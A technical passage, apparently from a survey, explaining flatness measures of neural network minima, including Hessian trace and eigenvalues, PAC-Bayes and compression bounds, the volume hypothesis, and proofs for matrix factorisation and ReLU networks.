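Φ is 0 if the whole ball qualifies and negative otherwise. Because of the division by N, even a slightly negative Φ means a tiny share when N is large. With a million weights, Φ = −0.001 means that only e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the ball qualifies. If the training error is constant throughout a box of half-width b, Φ is exactly 0 up to r = b, because the ball of radius b fits inside the box. Φ can stay close to 0 well beyond that, because a single corner where the error changes stops the box from growing but takes up almost none of the ball.

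Pittorino and colleagues compare local entropy with what they call local energy, the mean rise in training error under noise proportional to each weight's size. If half of the nearby weight settings keep the error unchanged and the other half raise it, the local entropy is the same whether that rise is 1 percentage point or 50, but the local energy is 0.5 points in the first case and 25 in the second. Still, the two measures were strongly correlated in the small networks where the researchers could compute both.

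### Links for a quadratic loss

Near a minimum, the rise in loss is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. If H is diagonal, with curvatures h₁, …, h_N, this becomes

½(h₁δ₁² + h₂δ₂² + … + h_Nδ_N²).

In a box, each term is largest when its weight moves by the full b, and the signs make no difference. Every corner therefore has the same rise, ½b² × trace. Setting this equal to τ gives

b = √(2τ / trace).

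In a ball, the worst step spends its whole length on the steepest direction, so the rise is ½ρ²λ₁. The largest ball that keeps the rise within τ has radius

r = √(2τ / λ₁).

For random noise, the mean rise in loss depends only on the mean of each δᵢ². For uniform noise between −b and b, that mean is b²/3, so the mean rise is b² × trace / 6, a third of the rise at the corners. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ, the mean rise is ρ² × trace / 2.

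Volume flatness measures the volume of an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2τ/hᵢ), which is proportional to their product. If any curvature hᵢ is zero, the volume is infinite. Over-parametrised networks typically have many zero curvatures, so under the quadratic approximation volume flatness cannot distinguish between their perfect solutions.

ε-sharpness depends on the shape of the neighbourhood used to measure it. Keskar and colleagues use a box and relate ε-sharpness to the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ₁. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses a ball instead and derives λ₁ε² / (2(1 + L)) for small ε. With a box of equal half-widths and a diagonal Hessian, the trace replaces λ₁ in this formula.

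One relation between b and r holds for any loss, quadratic or not. A box of half-width b contains the ball of radius b and fits inside the ball of radius b√N, so

r / √N ≤ b ≤ r.

For a network with 1.65 million weights, √N is about 1,285, so the two radii could be nearly equal or differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### A case where the rankings disagree

The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank a valley and a bowl in opposite orders, and so the ball and the box can too. Suppose the tolerance is τ = 0.01, the valley has curvatures 100 and 1, and the bowl has curvature 60 in both directions. The valley has the larger top eigenvalue (100 against 60), but the bowl has the larger trace (120 against 101).

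| Measure | Valley (100, 1) | Bowl (60, 60) | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat radius b | 0.0141 | 0.0129 | valley |
| Radius r of the ball | 0.0141 | 0.0183 | bowl |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 60 | bowl |
| Trace | 101 | 120 | valley |
| Mean rise under uniform noise of up to 0.01 per weight | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | valley |
| Area where the rise is below τ | 0.0063 | 0.0010 | valley |

In the valley, the second weight adds almost nothing to the rise in loss, so the box can be nearly as wide as the ball. In the bowl, a corner of the box is √2 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, and the loss rises just as fast in that direction, so b is r/√2. The area differs most between the two, and is six times as large for the valley because it includes the space along the valley floor.

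In a network with more weights, many small curvatures can together add more to the trace than a few large ones. If the top eigenvalue is 100 and a million others are 0.001 each, the small ones add 1,000 to the trace. They limit b but do not affect r. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found a long tail of this kind in a language model with about 168 million weights. The spectrum often split into a group of large eigenvalues and a tail. The layer that turns the model's internal state into word scores dominated the large group, while eigenvalues in the tail fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. In such a tail, the eigenvalues ranked 1,000 to 10,000 add about as much to the trace as those ranked 10,000 to 100,000.

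### When the Hessian is not diagonal

The Hessian of a real network has entries off the diagonal, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. The loss therefore rises by different amounts at different corners of the box. At the corner b × s, where s is a list of plus and minus ones, the rise is ½b² × sᵀHs. Averaged over all the corners, the off-diagonal terms cancel, which leaves ½b² × trace. The rise at the worst corner is at least this average, so √(2τ / trace) is now an upper limit on b instead of its exact value. Every corner lies at a distance of b√N from the centre, so the rise is at most ½b²Nλ₁, and b is at least √(2τ / (Nλ₁)).

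The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows the difference. At its minimum (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 2, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. In the quadratic approximation, the loss rises by 4b² at the corners where both weights move in the same direction and by 0 where they move in opposite directions, so the average over the corners is 2b². With τ = 0.01, the trace formula gives b = 0.071, but the rise at the worst corners limits b to 0.05, or 0.049 without the approximation. A valley with the same eigenvalues lined up with the axes would have b = 0.071. The top eigenvalue, the trace and the ball are the same for both valleys, but the box depends on the valley's direction relative to the weight axes.

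The trace formula can greatly overestimate b in a large network. Suppose the loss curves in only one direction, and this direction mixes all N weights equally. At the worst corner, where every weight moves the harmful way, the loss rises by N times the average amount. With a million weights, the true b is a thousand times smaller than the formula's estimate.

The mean rise under uniform noise is still b² × trace / 6, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average when the noise is independent with mean zero. In the extreme case with a million weights, the rise at the worst corner of the box is three million times the mean rise.

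### What curvature misses at larger distances

Curvature at a point may not predict the loss some distance away. For example, with a single weight w, the loss min(50w², 0.005) has curvature 100 at zero but never rises above 0.005, so its flat radius at τ = 0.01 is infinite. The loss 10⁶w⁴ has zero curvature at zero but reaches 0.01 at w = 0.01. The second loss is flatter by curvature but has a far smaller flat radius.

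The slope of the loss also matters, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the slope cancels out of average-case sharpness for small noise, since steps in opposite directions offset each other. It does not cancel in worst-case sharpness. Within a small ball of radius ρ, the slope raises the loss by roughly ρ times the length of the gradient (the vector of slopes), while the contribution from curvature grows with ρ². If the gradient has length 0.01 and points along a direction with curvature 10, the slope contributes more than the curvature until ρ reaches 0.002. Below that radius, worst-case sharpness mostly measures how far training was from reaching a minimum.

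Keskar and colleagues published measurements that allow a rough check of the quadratic approximation. They computed ε-sharpness at ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.0005 for six networks, each trained with small and with large batches. Halving ε would divide the sharpness by 4 if the loss were quadratic and by 2 if it were linear. The ratios of their average sharpness values range from 1.5 to 5.3. Some of this spread comes from variation between runs and from an inexact search for the maximum, but a quadratic does not fit all twelve cases.

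Meterez and colleagues tested the approximation over longer distances. They trained their language model on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every tenth of training. From each saved point, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss and compared the result with ordinary training. With a batch size of 64, the approximation that started halfway through training failed almost at once. The one that started at 70% predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for another 1.9% of the token budget, and the one that started at 90% did so for 8.4%. This is good evidence for the quadratic approximation late in training, which is when it matters for flatness. But their approximation leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative, and training steps do not move toward the corner of a box where the loss is highest, so the loss there could still behave differently.

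Training error and test scores are further from quadratic. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models with 7 to 8 billion weights kept the same benchmark scores under random weight noise up to a certain size, beyond which the scores collapsed. A small step in the worst direction was enough to ruin the scores. The plateau appeared when the benchmark counted answers as right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when scores were based on the probabilities the model assigned.

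Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, therefore define versions of the trace and the top eigenvalue at a finite distance. For the trace, they divide the mean rise under noise by σ², where each weight's noise has a standard deviation of σ times the weight's size. As σ shrinks, this approaches half the trace of a Hessian that they scale by the sizes of the weights. For the top eigenvalue, they look for the direction v with the largest

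(L(w + σv′) + L(w − σv′) − 2L(w)) / σ²,

where v has length 1 and v′ is v with each entry multiplied by the size of the matching weight. Adding the losses on both sides cancels the slope. Their largest σ is 0.5, which moves a typical weight by a large fraction of its size. For explaining generalisation gaps, the choice of σ mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue.

### Estimating the measures in a large network

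The Hessian H of a network with 1.65 million weights has about 2.7 trillion entries, too many to compute in practice, so the standard methods use only products of H with a vector v. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software package for such measurements, describes how to compute these products. The method finds the gradient g, multiplies it by v to get the single number gᵀv, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. The result is Hv, and getting it takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass through the network.

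Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue. It starts from a random v, replaces it with Hv, scales the result back to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, the part along the second eigenvector shrinks a hundredfold per round relative to the part along the first, but if they are 10 and 9.9, it shrinks by only 1%. Lanczos's method also multiplies by H repeatedly, but it keeps the information from every round in a small matrix, whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. With several random starting vectors, it can estimate the whole spectrum, which is how Meterez and colleagues found the long tail.

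Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H by drawing a random vector v of plus and minus ones, computing vᵀHv and averaging over many draws. For the Hessian at (1, 1) above, vᵀHv is 8 or 0 with equal probability, and the average is the trace, 4. Each value is also the rise in loss at a corner of the box divided by ½b², so Hutchinson's method samples corners of the box. Under the quadratic approximation, the largest value drawn gives a tighter upper limit on b than the average does, although in a large network random draws will almost never hit the worst corner.

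Noise sampling is a simpler method that adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the increase in loss. It needs no derivatives and works for training error as well as loss, at any distance. It can't estimate local entropy in large networks, because no feasible number of draws would detect a share as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Pittorino and colleagues computed local entropy for networks with one hidden layer by belief propagation, which estimates the share without drawing samples. They describe doing this for general architectures as an open problem.

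The usual way to find worst-case sharpness is gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps uphill and pulls the weights back into the permitted region if they have left it. Keskar and colleagues used 10 iterations of a related optimiser, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps were usually enough. SAM takes only one step, of length ρ along the gradient, because it must repeat the calculation throughout training. For a box, the matching step moves every weight by b, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.

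A single gradient step can miss the direction in which the loss rises most. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, suppose training has stopped at (0, 0.1). The gradient there points along the shallow direction, so a single step of 0.0141 raises the loss by 0.0015. The highest rise within that distance is about 0.010, nearly all of it from the steep direction. Further steps find the steep direction if they start slightly off the valley floor.

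The same search can also estimate b. It runs gradient ascent in a box of half-width b, then widens the box if the rise in loss is below τ and shrinks it if the rise is above τ. If the search misses the worst point in the box, it can overestimate b. Interval arithmetic errs towards underestimating b, so together the two methods give an upper and a lower limit.

Hessian methods are hard to use on large language models, because their fast attention code often lacks second derivatives and finding an eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the direction of the next training update and finds the smallest step size, η_c, that leaves the loss higher than it started. It defines "critical sharpness" as 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the step until it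 has bracketed η_c, then halves the bracket four times. This usually takes five or six forward passes, and the paper applies it to models with up to 7 billion weights. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the top one. Like b, it fixes the permitted rise in loss, here at zero, and measures a distance, but it does so in only one direction and doesn't measure how close the worst corner is.

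## Why might a flat minimum generalise better?

The drawing of two valleys and a shifted curve relies on the assumption that switching from training to test data changes the loss much as a small shift in the weights would. Three other arguments for flat minima don't need this assumption. The oldest is that a flat minimum has a short description. The second comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of networks that tolerate random noise in their weights. The third, the volume argument, is that flat minima fill so much of the weight space that training is very unlikely to miss them.

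### Fewer digits for the weights

A weight that can move by 0.1 either way without harm needs about one decimal place to record, while one that can move by only 0.0001 needs about four. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count the bits by adding up −log₂(half-width) over all the weights, using the largest box that stays under the tolerable training error. In the two-weight bowl from earlier, the square box takes 6.7 bits and the best rectangle takes 4.3.

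Description length matters because there are few short descriptions. Suppose a network gets at least 10% of all possible inputs wrong. The chance that it gets 1,000 random training examples right is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵². There are only 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions of 100 bits, so the chance that any such network among them fits the training set is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵² = 2⁻⁵². A 100-bit network that fits all 1,000 examples therefore almost certainly has a test error below 10%. For 200-bit descriptions, of which there are 2²⁰⁰, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

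The calculation works only if someone fixes the code before seeing the training data. Otherwise they could give the shortest code to whichever network fits. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior, since a network with a k-bit description gets a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Adding up −log₂(half-width) implies a prior under which a weight near 30 takes no more bits to record than a weight near 0 at the same precision.

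Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own derivation compares the probability distribution over the weights implied by the training set with the one that complete knowledge of the task would imply. They assume that every minimum of the training error lies close to a peak of the complete-knowledge distribution, and that those peaks are not sharp, which is true if some weights need not be exact to model the task. So they partly assume that good solutions are flat, and their argument gives no reason to prefer a flat minimum on a task whose only good solutions need precise weights. Their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), uses a prior over input-output functions that depends on the training set, so the counting guarantee does not directly apply to it.

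### Flat minimum search

Flat minimum search, the algorithm that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built on this argument, minimises the training error plus a multiple of the description length. Measuring the largest box directly would be too slow, so the algorithm estimates it from each weight's sensitivity, the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. Moving every weight to the edge of the box may change the output by at most a set amount c, and each weight must account for the same share of that change. In a network with N weights and one output o, the half-width of weight i is then

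c / (N × |∂o/∂wᵢ|).

Equal shares give the largest box for a given c, just as a square is the largest rectangle with a given perimeter. If two weights have sensitivities of 1 and 10, and the output may change by 0.2, each weight's share is 0.1 and the half-widths are 0.1 and 0.01.

With these half-widths, the description length is the sum of log₂|∂o/∂wᵢ| plus a constant. Halving the output's sensitivity to a weight saves one bit whether that sensitivity is large or small, so the algorithm can save bits with little effect on the output by making unimportant weights even less important. In the experiments it switched off whole units this way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note that without the rule of equal shares, the method would only reduce sensitivity in general, which earlier algorithms already did.

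Their main test is a small classification task in which the class of a point in a plane depends on whether its x-coordinate is above zero. They mislabelled 5% of the points and added noise to the positions, so no classifier could get below 9.27% error. They then trained ten networks with ordinary backpropagation and ten with flat minimum search, from the same starting weights and on the same 200 points. On 120,000 test points, backpropagation averaged 10.5% error and flat minimum search averaged 9.35%, doing better in all ten comparisons.

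The flat networks ended with a single working hidden unit, which had a weight of 30 or −30 on the x-coordinate and ignored the y-coordinate. A minimum with such a large weight can still be flat. If the unit is a standard sigmoid, its output at x = 0.2 is 0.998 with a weight of 30 and 0.993 with a weight of 25, so the exact weight hardly matters. A penalty on large weights would discourage this solution.

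The test is weak evidence that flatness itself helped. The ordinary networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data with nothing to stop them fitting the mislabelled points. Flat minimum search also removed unneeded units, which would help on such a simple task even if flatness did not. In predictions of the German stock index, flat minimum search beat a penalty on large weights and a method that deletes unimportant weights by up to 63% on a score for correctly predicted changes. However, the training sets had only 24 to 320 examples.

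### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") makes the description-length argument precise, and it replaces the single trained network with a cloud of networks around it. Before seeing the data, choose a probability distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training, choose another distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

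test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

The error of Q is the average error of networks drawn from it. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. Dividing it by ln 2 gives roughly the number of bits needed to send a random draw from Q to someone who knows only P.

Suppose P is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around some starting weights w₀, and Q is the same noise around the trained weights w. Then

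KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The table gives the penalty (the square-root term) for 50,000 examples, trained weights at a distance of 20 from w₀, and δ = 0.05.

| Noise σ | KL | Bits per training example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With a penalty of 0.89, the bound allows almost any test error. With a penalty of 0.22 and a training error of 3% under noise, it guarantees a test error of at most about 25%. Flatness matters because the training error in the bound is that of the noisy network. For a sharp network, σ must be small to keep this error low, which makes the penalty large, while a flat network allows a larger σ and so a smaller penalty. But tolerating σ = 0.2 is a demanding condition, because in a network with a million weights the noise has a length of about 200, ten times the distance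 between the weights and w₀.

The same theorem applies to a box. Suppose the training error of a network with N weights stays constant when every weight moves by up to b. Let Q be uniform over that box, and let P be uniform over a larger box of half-width R that contains it. The noise then adds nothing to the training error, and KL is the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes, N ln(R/b). For a network of Inception's size, with 1.65 million weights, R = 1 and b = 0.01 give a KL of 7.6 million. With 50,000 examples the penalty is 8.7, so the bound allows an error above 100% and is vacuous. KL is this large because every weight adds ln(R/b) to it. In the Gaussian example the prior is as narrow as Q, so KL comes only from the distance between their centres.

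The Gaussian bound depends on distance as much as on flatness. A network at a distance of 10 that tolerates σ = 0.1 has the same KL, 5,000, as one at a distance of 20 that tolerates σ = 0.2. The bound covers only the noisy network. It also does not rank networks by test error, since a network with a bound of 30% can have a lower test error than one with a bound of 25%.

### From the first useful bounds to language models

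Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained the networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the SGD solution, they used gradient descent on the bound to adjust the weights and a separate noise level for each weight. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the penalty counted only how far the weights had moved from there. The table shows three of their networks.

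| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Test error, noisy network | Bound on the noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| two of 600 units | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |

The bounds are five to six times the error they cover, and across these three networks they rise as the test error falls. They come from a sharper form of the theorem; the square-root form would give about 24% for the smallest network. The bound does differ between learning and memorising. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the smallest network on random labels, KL rose from about 5,000 to 201,000 and the bound became vacuous. With the true labels, the SGD solution stayed well inside the final noise cloud, whose training error was below 3%. This is good evidence that SGD had found a solution in a wide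 region of low training error.

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) argued from the same theory that sharpness cannot guarantee generalisation unless the norm, or overall size, of the weights is also taken into account. They split the noisy network's training loss into the trained network's loss without noise and the increase caused by noise, which is average-case sharpness. Because they centred the prior on zero, the distance in the penalty is the norm. Their bound has a looser constant, which would raise the penalty of 0.22 above to 1.27, so they used it to compare networks rather than certify them.

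In one experiment, they trained an image network on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, and test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked the rise poorly. The norm tracked it better, and so did the two together. At equal sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms, so the norm seems to account for most of the combined measure's advantage over sharpness alone. In another experiment, on MNIST, test error kept falling as they widened a small network beyond the 32 hidden units it needed to fit the training set. The combined measure also fell up to 128 units, but it did not explain the further improvement.

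Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, derived a PAC-Bayes bound in which flatness appears as the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This sum reflects the volume of the low-loss region, whatever its orientation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes line up with the weight axes, which Jia and Su argued can badly underestimate the flatness of over-parametrised networks. But their own theorem requires every eigenvalue to be positive, and they acknowledge that in practice the number of non-zero eigenvalues is only about the number of training examples. Their prior also depends on the training data, because it covers a neighbourhood of the trained weights, whereas the standard theorem requires a prior chosen beforehand. The bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to the large networks in their experiments.

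According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), many standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of language models were still vacuous. The tightest bounds come from compressing the model, because if it can be encoded in L bits, L × ln 2 replaces the KL term. The previous record relied on rounding every weight to four bits, which works only if the model still performs well after rounding. This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument.

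In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) obtained a shorter code by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training data, and a teacher model, trained on real data, picks one candidate at each step. The code lists only the picks, because anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates and repeat the student's training. Each pick takes few bits to encode when the teacher and the student nearly agree.

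For language models trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per weight, this code takes about one bit per weight. The part of the bound proportional to code length then adds about 0.4 to the guaranteed loss per token, compared with 1.5 at four bits per weight. A model that guessed at random from the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. The full bound, which has a further term, was tighter than the one from an idealised four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and it tightened as the models grew to billions of weights. With the data held fixed, it also improved with model size, as the test loss did, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's bound got worse. Like the Gaussian bound, it applies to a stand-in, the student, rather than the network trained on the real data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses compression for the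 later training of language models on problems with checkable answers, compressing only the change from the pretrained weights.

Qiu and colleagues' code does not depend on how far the final weights can move. They found that larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, even though they had more weights to record. A short description is enough to guarantee generalisation, and flatness can provide one, but the best current guarantees for language models do not use flatness.

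### Volume

The volume hypothesis relies on how quickly a basin's volume grows with its width. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin that is 1% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ times the volume. The hypothesis would explain why training finds flat minima, but not why they generalise. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, proposed that flat minima generalise because they have wide margins. Moving the weights moves the boundaries between classes, so a network that stays accurate on the training data when its weights move must have boundaries well away from the training points.

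To see what bad minima look like, they created some deliberately. They trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, while also training it to give wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of similar images. The resulting network had 100% training accuracy and 28.2% test accuracy. An ordinary run from the same starting weights also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 97.1%. In a toy problem with two input values, they found bad minima close to every point saved along SGD's path, although SGD ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

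They estimated a basin's volume by moving from the minimum in 3,000 random directions, measuring the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1, and averaging rᴺ, where N is the number of weights. On SVHN, the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the bad ones. If the network had about 270,000 weights, like their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, good basins only about 9% wider than the bad ones would produce that gap.

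Huang and colleagues also designed a task on which a preference for flat minima is harmful. The best boundary between two classes was a circle that passed very close to the training points on both sides. SGD instead found irregular boundaries that kept a wide margin from most of the points.

The poisoning experiment compares ordinary minima with artificial ones, so it does not show whether volume distinguishes between the solutions that training normally finds. A poisoned network also has to fit more examples, and each extra example restricts the weights further. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that adding even about 3% more images with wrong labels made the basins noticeably smaller. Adding correctly labelled images almost always shrank the basins too, though by less, and improved test accuracy. So a small basin can result from learning more about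 the task as well as from memorising wrong labels. In the loss landscape of a small dataset, the better solutions that come from more data have basins too small for training to find.

The volume estimates are also rough. Because the method raises each distance r to a very high power, the average depends almost entirely on the longest distance found. It measures along straight lines from the minimum, so it misses parts of the basin that curve away. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between minima are large enough to outweigh these errors. Huang and colleagues leave open how to define volume when rescaling the weights does not change the function, and how to turn their observations into a guarantee. The total volume across basins matters too, since many small basins can together hold more volume than one large one.

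Drawing random weights until a network fits the training set avoids measuring basins. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) did this for two-class problems with up to 32 training examples, and the networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noted that a study with more data had found the opposite, and tested whether training set size explains the conflict. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and a counting method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over a typical network that fits the training set perfectly generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 and 600 images. This suggests that SGD's bias towards certain solutions matters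 most when data is scarce, though 600 images is far fewer than in ordinary training.

The total volume of the solutions can be expressed as a description length. If random weights produce a particular function with probability p, finding it takes about 1/p draws, and the counting argument applies with log₂(1/p) bits. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat volume as a consequence of simplicity: random weights tend to produce simple functions, so simple functions take up more of the space. They add that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, so volume in the training landscape cannot explain it alone. Since p is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute the function, it can be large even if each minimum among them is sharp.

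## In simple models, does flatness provably imply generalisation?

In a few simple models, researchers can work out which solutions are flattest and prove how well they perform on new data. Flatness guarantees generalisation in some of these models but not in others, and a small change to the network, the data or the loss can determine whether it does.

Several of the proofs start from the same formula. If a network f fits every training example exactly under squared loss, then

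trace = (2/n) × (‖∇f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖∇f(xₙ)‖²),

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the vector of slopes of the network's output on example i with respect to each weight. A perfect fit is therefore flat if its outputs on the training examples respond weakly to changes in the weights. A proof of generalisation has to show that only simple functions have this property.

### Matrices: how a small trace forces a simple solution

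The clearest positive result concerns recovering a matrix from a few measurements. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank r if it is a sum of r rank-one matrices but no fewer. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but about 10,000 numbers can describe it. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, studied a model that writes the unknown matrix as a product LRᵀ. The weights are the entries of L and R, which may have far more columns than the true rank requires.

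Suppose the matrix is 2 × 2, with 1, 1 in the top row and 1, x in the bottom row, and the training data give every entry except x. Every value of x is then a perfect fit. Each entry is the product of a row of L (l₁ or l₂) with a row of R (r₁ or r₂). If the loss is the sum of the squared errors on the three known entries, the trace at a perfect fit is

2 × (2‖l₁‖² + ‖l₂‖² + 2‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖²).

The rows l₁ and r₁ count twice because each contributes to two known entries. Many choices of L and R give the same x, and the smallest trace among them is

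4√(8 + x² + 4|x − 1|).

This is 13.9 at x = 0, 12 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 2. The minimum is at x = 1, the only value that makes the matrix rank one. The flattest solution therefore fills in the missing entry by continuing the pattern in the known entries.

The square root in this formula is the nuclear norm of the matrix after each entry is weighted by how often the data cover its row and column. A nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make it up. The term |x − 1| has a kink where the second piece vanishes, so the minimum falls exactly there. In larger matrices, minimising the nuclear norm also tends to remove pieces, leaving a matrix of low rank.

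Ding and colleagues measure flatness by a scaled trace, which for square matrices is the ordinary trace divided by the number of rows. They assume that the measurements are random and Gaussian, and that their number is proportional to the true matrix's rank times its larger dimension. With high probability, every flattest solution then recovers the true matrix exactly, however many columns L and R have. The same holds for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. When the data are individual entries of the matrix, as in the example, they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

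Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the argument to products of two or more matrices. They assume that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every rank-one matrix (the restricted isometry property). The smallest trace among factorisations of a matrix M is then approximately a fixed multiple of a power of M's nuclear norm, so the flattest perfect fit has nearly the smallest nuclear norm. With Gaussian measurements, the flattest fit's test loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared entries does badly. With 2,000 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix, its expected error is 80% of the true matrix's squared size.

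Even here, the result depends on the architecture. If every matrix in the product must be diagonal, flatness favours solutions with few non-zero entries, but Gatmiry and colleagues note that this effect disappears as the number of matrices grows. With full matrices, flatness favours a small nuclear norm for any number of matrices.

### Networks with one input: flat solutions cannot fit noise

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one layer of these units and a single number as input computes a line with bends in it. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2024) studies these networks under squared loss with noisy labels. It calls a solution flat if the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which is the largest curvature at that point, is at most 2/η, where η is the step size of gradient descent.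 In a valley of curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

They proved that flat solutions cannot bend much. If the slope changes by sⱼ at the point tⱼ, then

Σⱼ |sⱼ| g(tⱼ) ≤ ½ × top eigenvalue − ½ + R√(2L),

where L is the training loss, the inputs lie between −R and R, and R is at least 1. The weight g(t) is largest near the middle of the data and falls to zero at the outermost training points. The bound does not depend on the number of units.

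This rules out fitting noise exactly. Suppose n evenly spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise of size σ. Neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so a line joining them all changes slope by about σn at each point, or σn² in total. The top eigenvalue must then be at least of order σn², so gradient descent could stay at such a solution only with a step size of order 1/n² or smaller.

For flat solutions with bounded outputs, the generalisation gap in loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies only to the interior of the data, which can be the middle two thirds for uniformly spread inputs. If the solution also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its squared error against the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), nearly the best possible rate for functions of this kind. Qiao and colleagues did not prove that gradient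 descent reaches this training loss, but it did in their experiments.

### Many inputs: the guarantee weakens

Near the outermost training points, where g is close to zero, a flat network can bend sharply. With one input there are only two such edges, but data in many dimensions have an edge in every direction. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied this effect for inputs spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, again with squared loss and a limit on the top eigenvalue. The generalisation gap still goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples with 10 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 100. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), so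 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it for any number of inputs.

Flat solutions do worse because of what Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. In a high-dimensional ball, a ReLU unit can easily be oriented so that only a few training examples activate it. Curvature is an average over all the examples, so such a unit adds little to it even if its weights are large. Using such units, the network can fit the noise in a few examples at a time while staying flat.

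Gradient descent does find these solutions. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With a large step size, each unit was active on at most a tenth of the examples and the mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a small step size and a penalty on large weights, the error was 0.055. The comparison changes two settings at once, but the theory predicts shattering for a flat solution without a limit on its weights.

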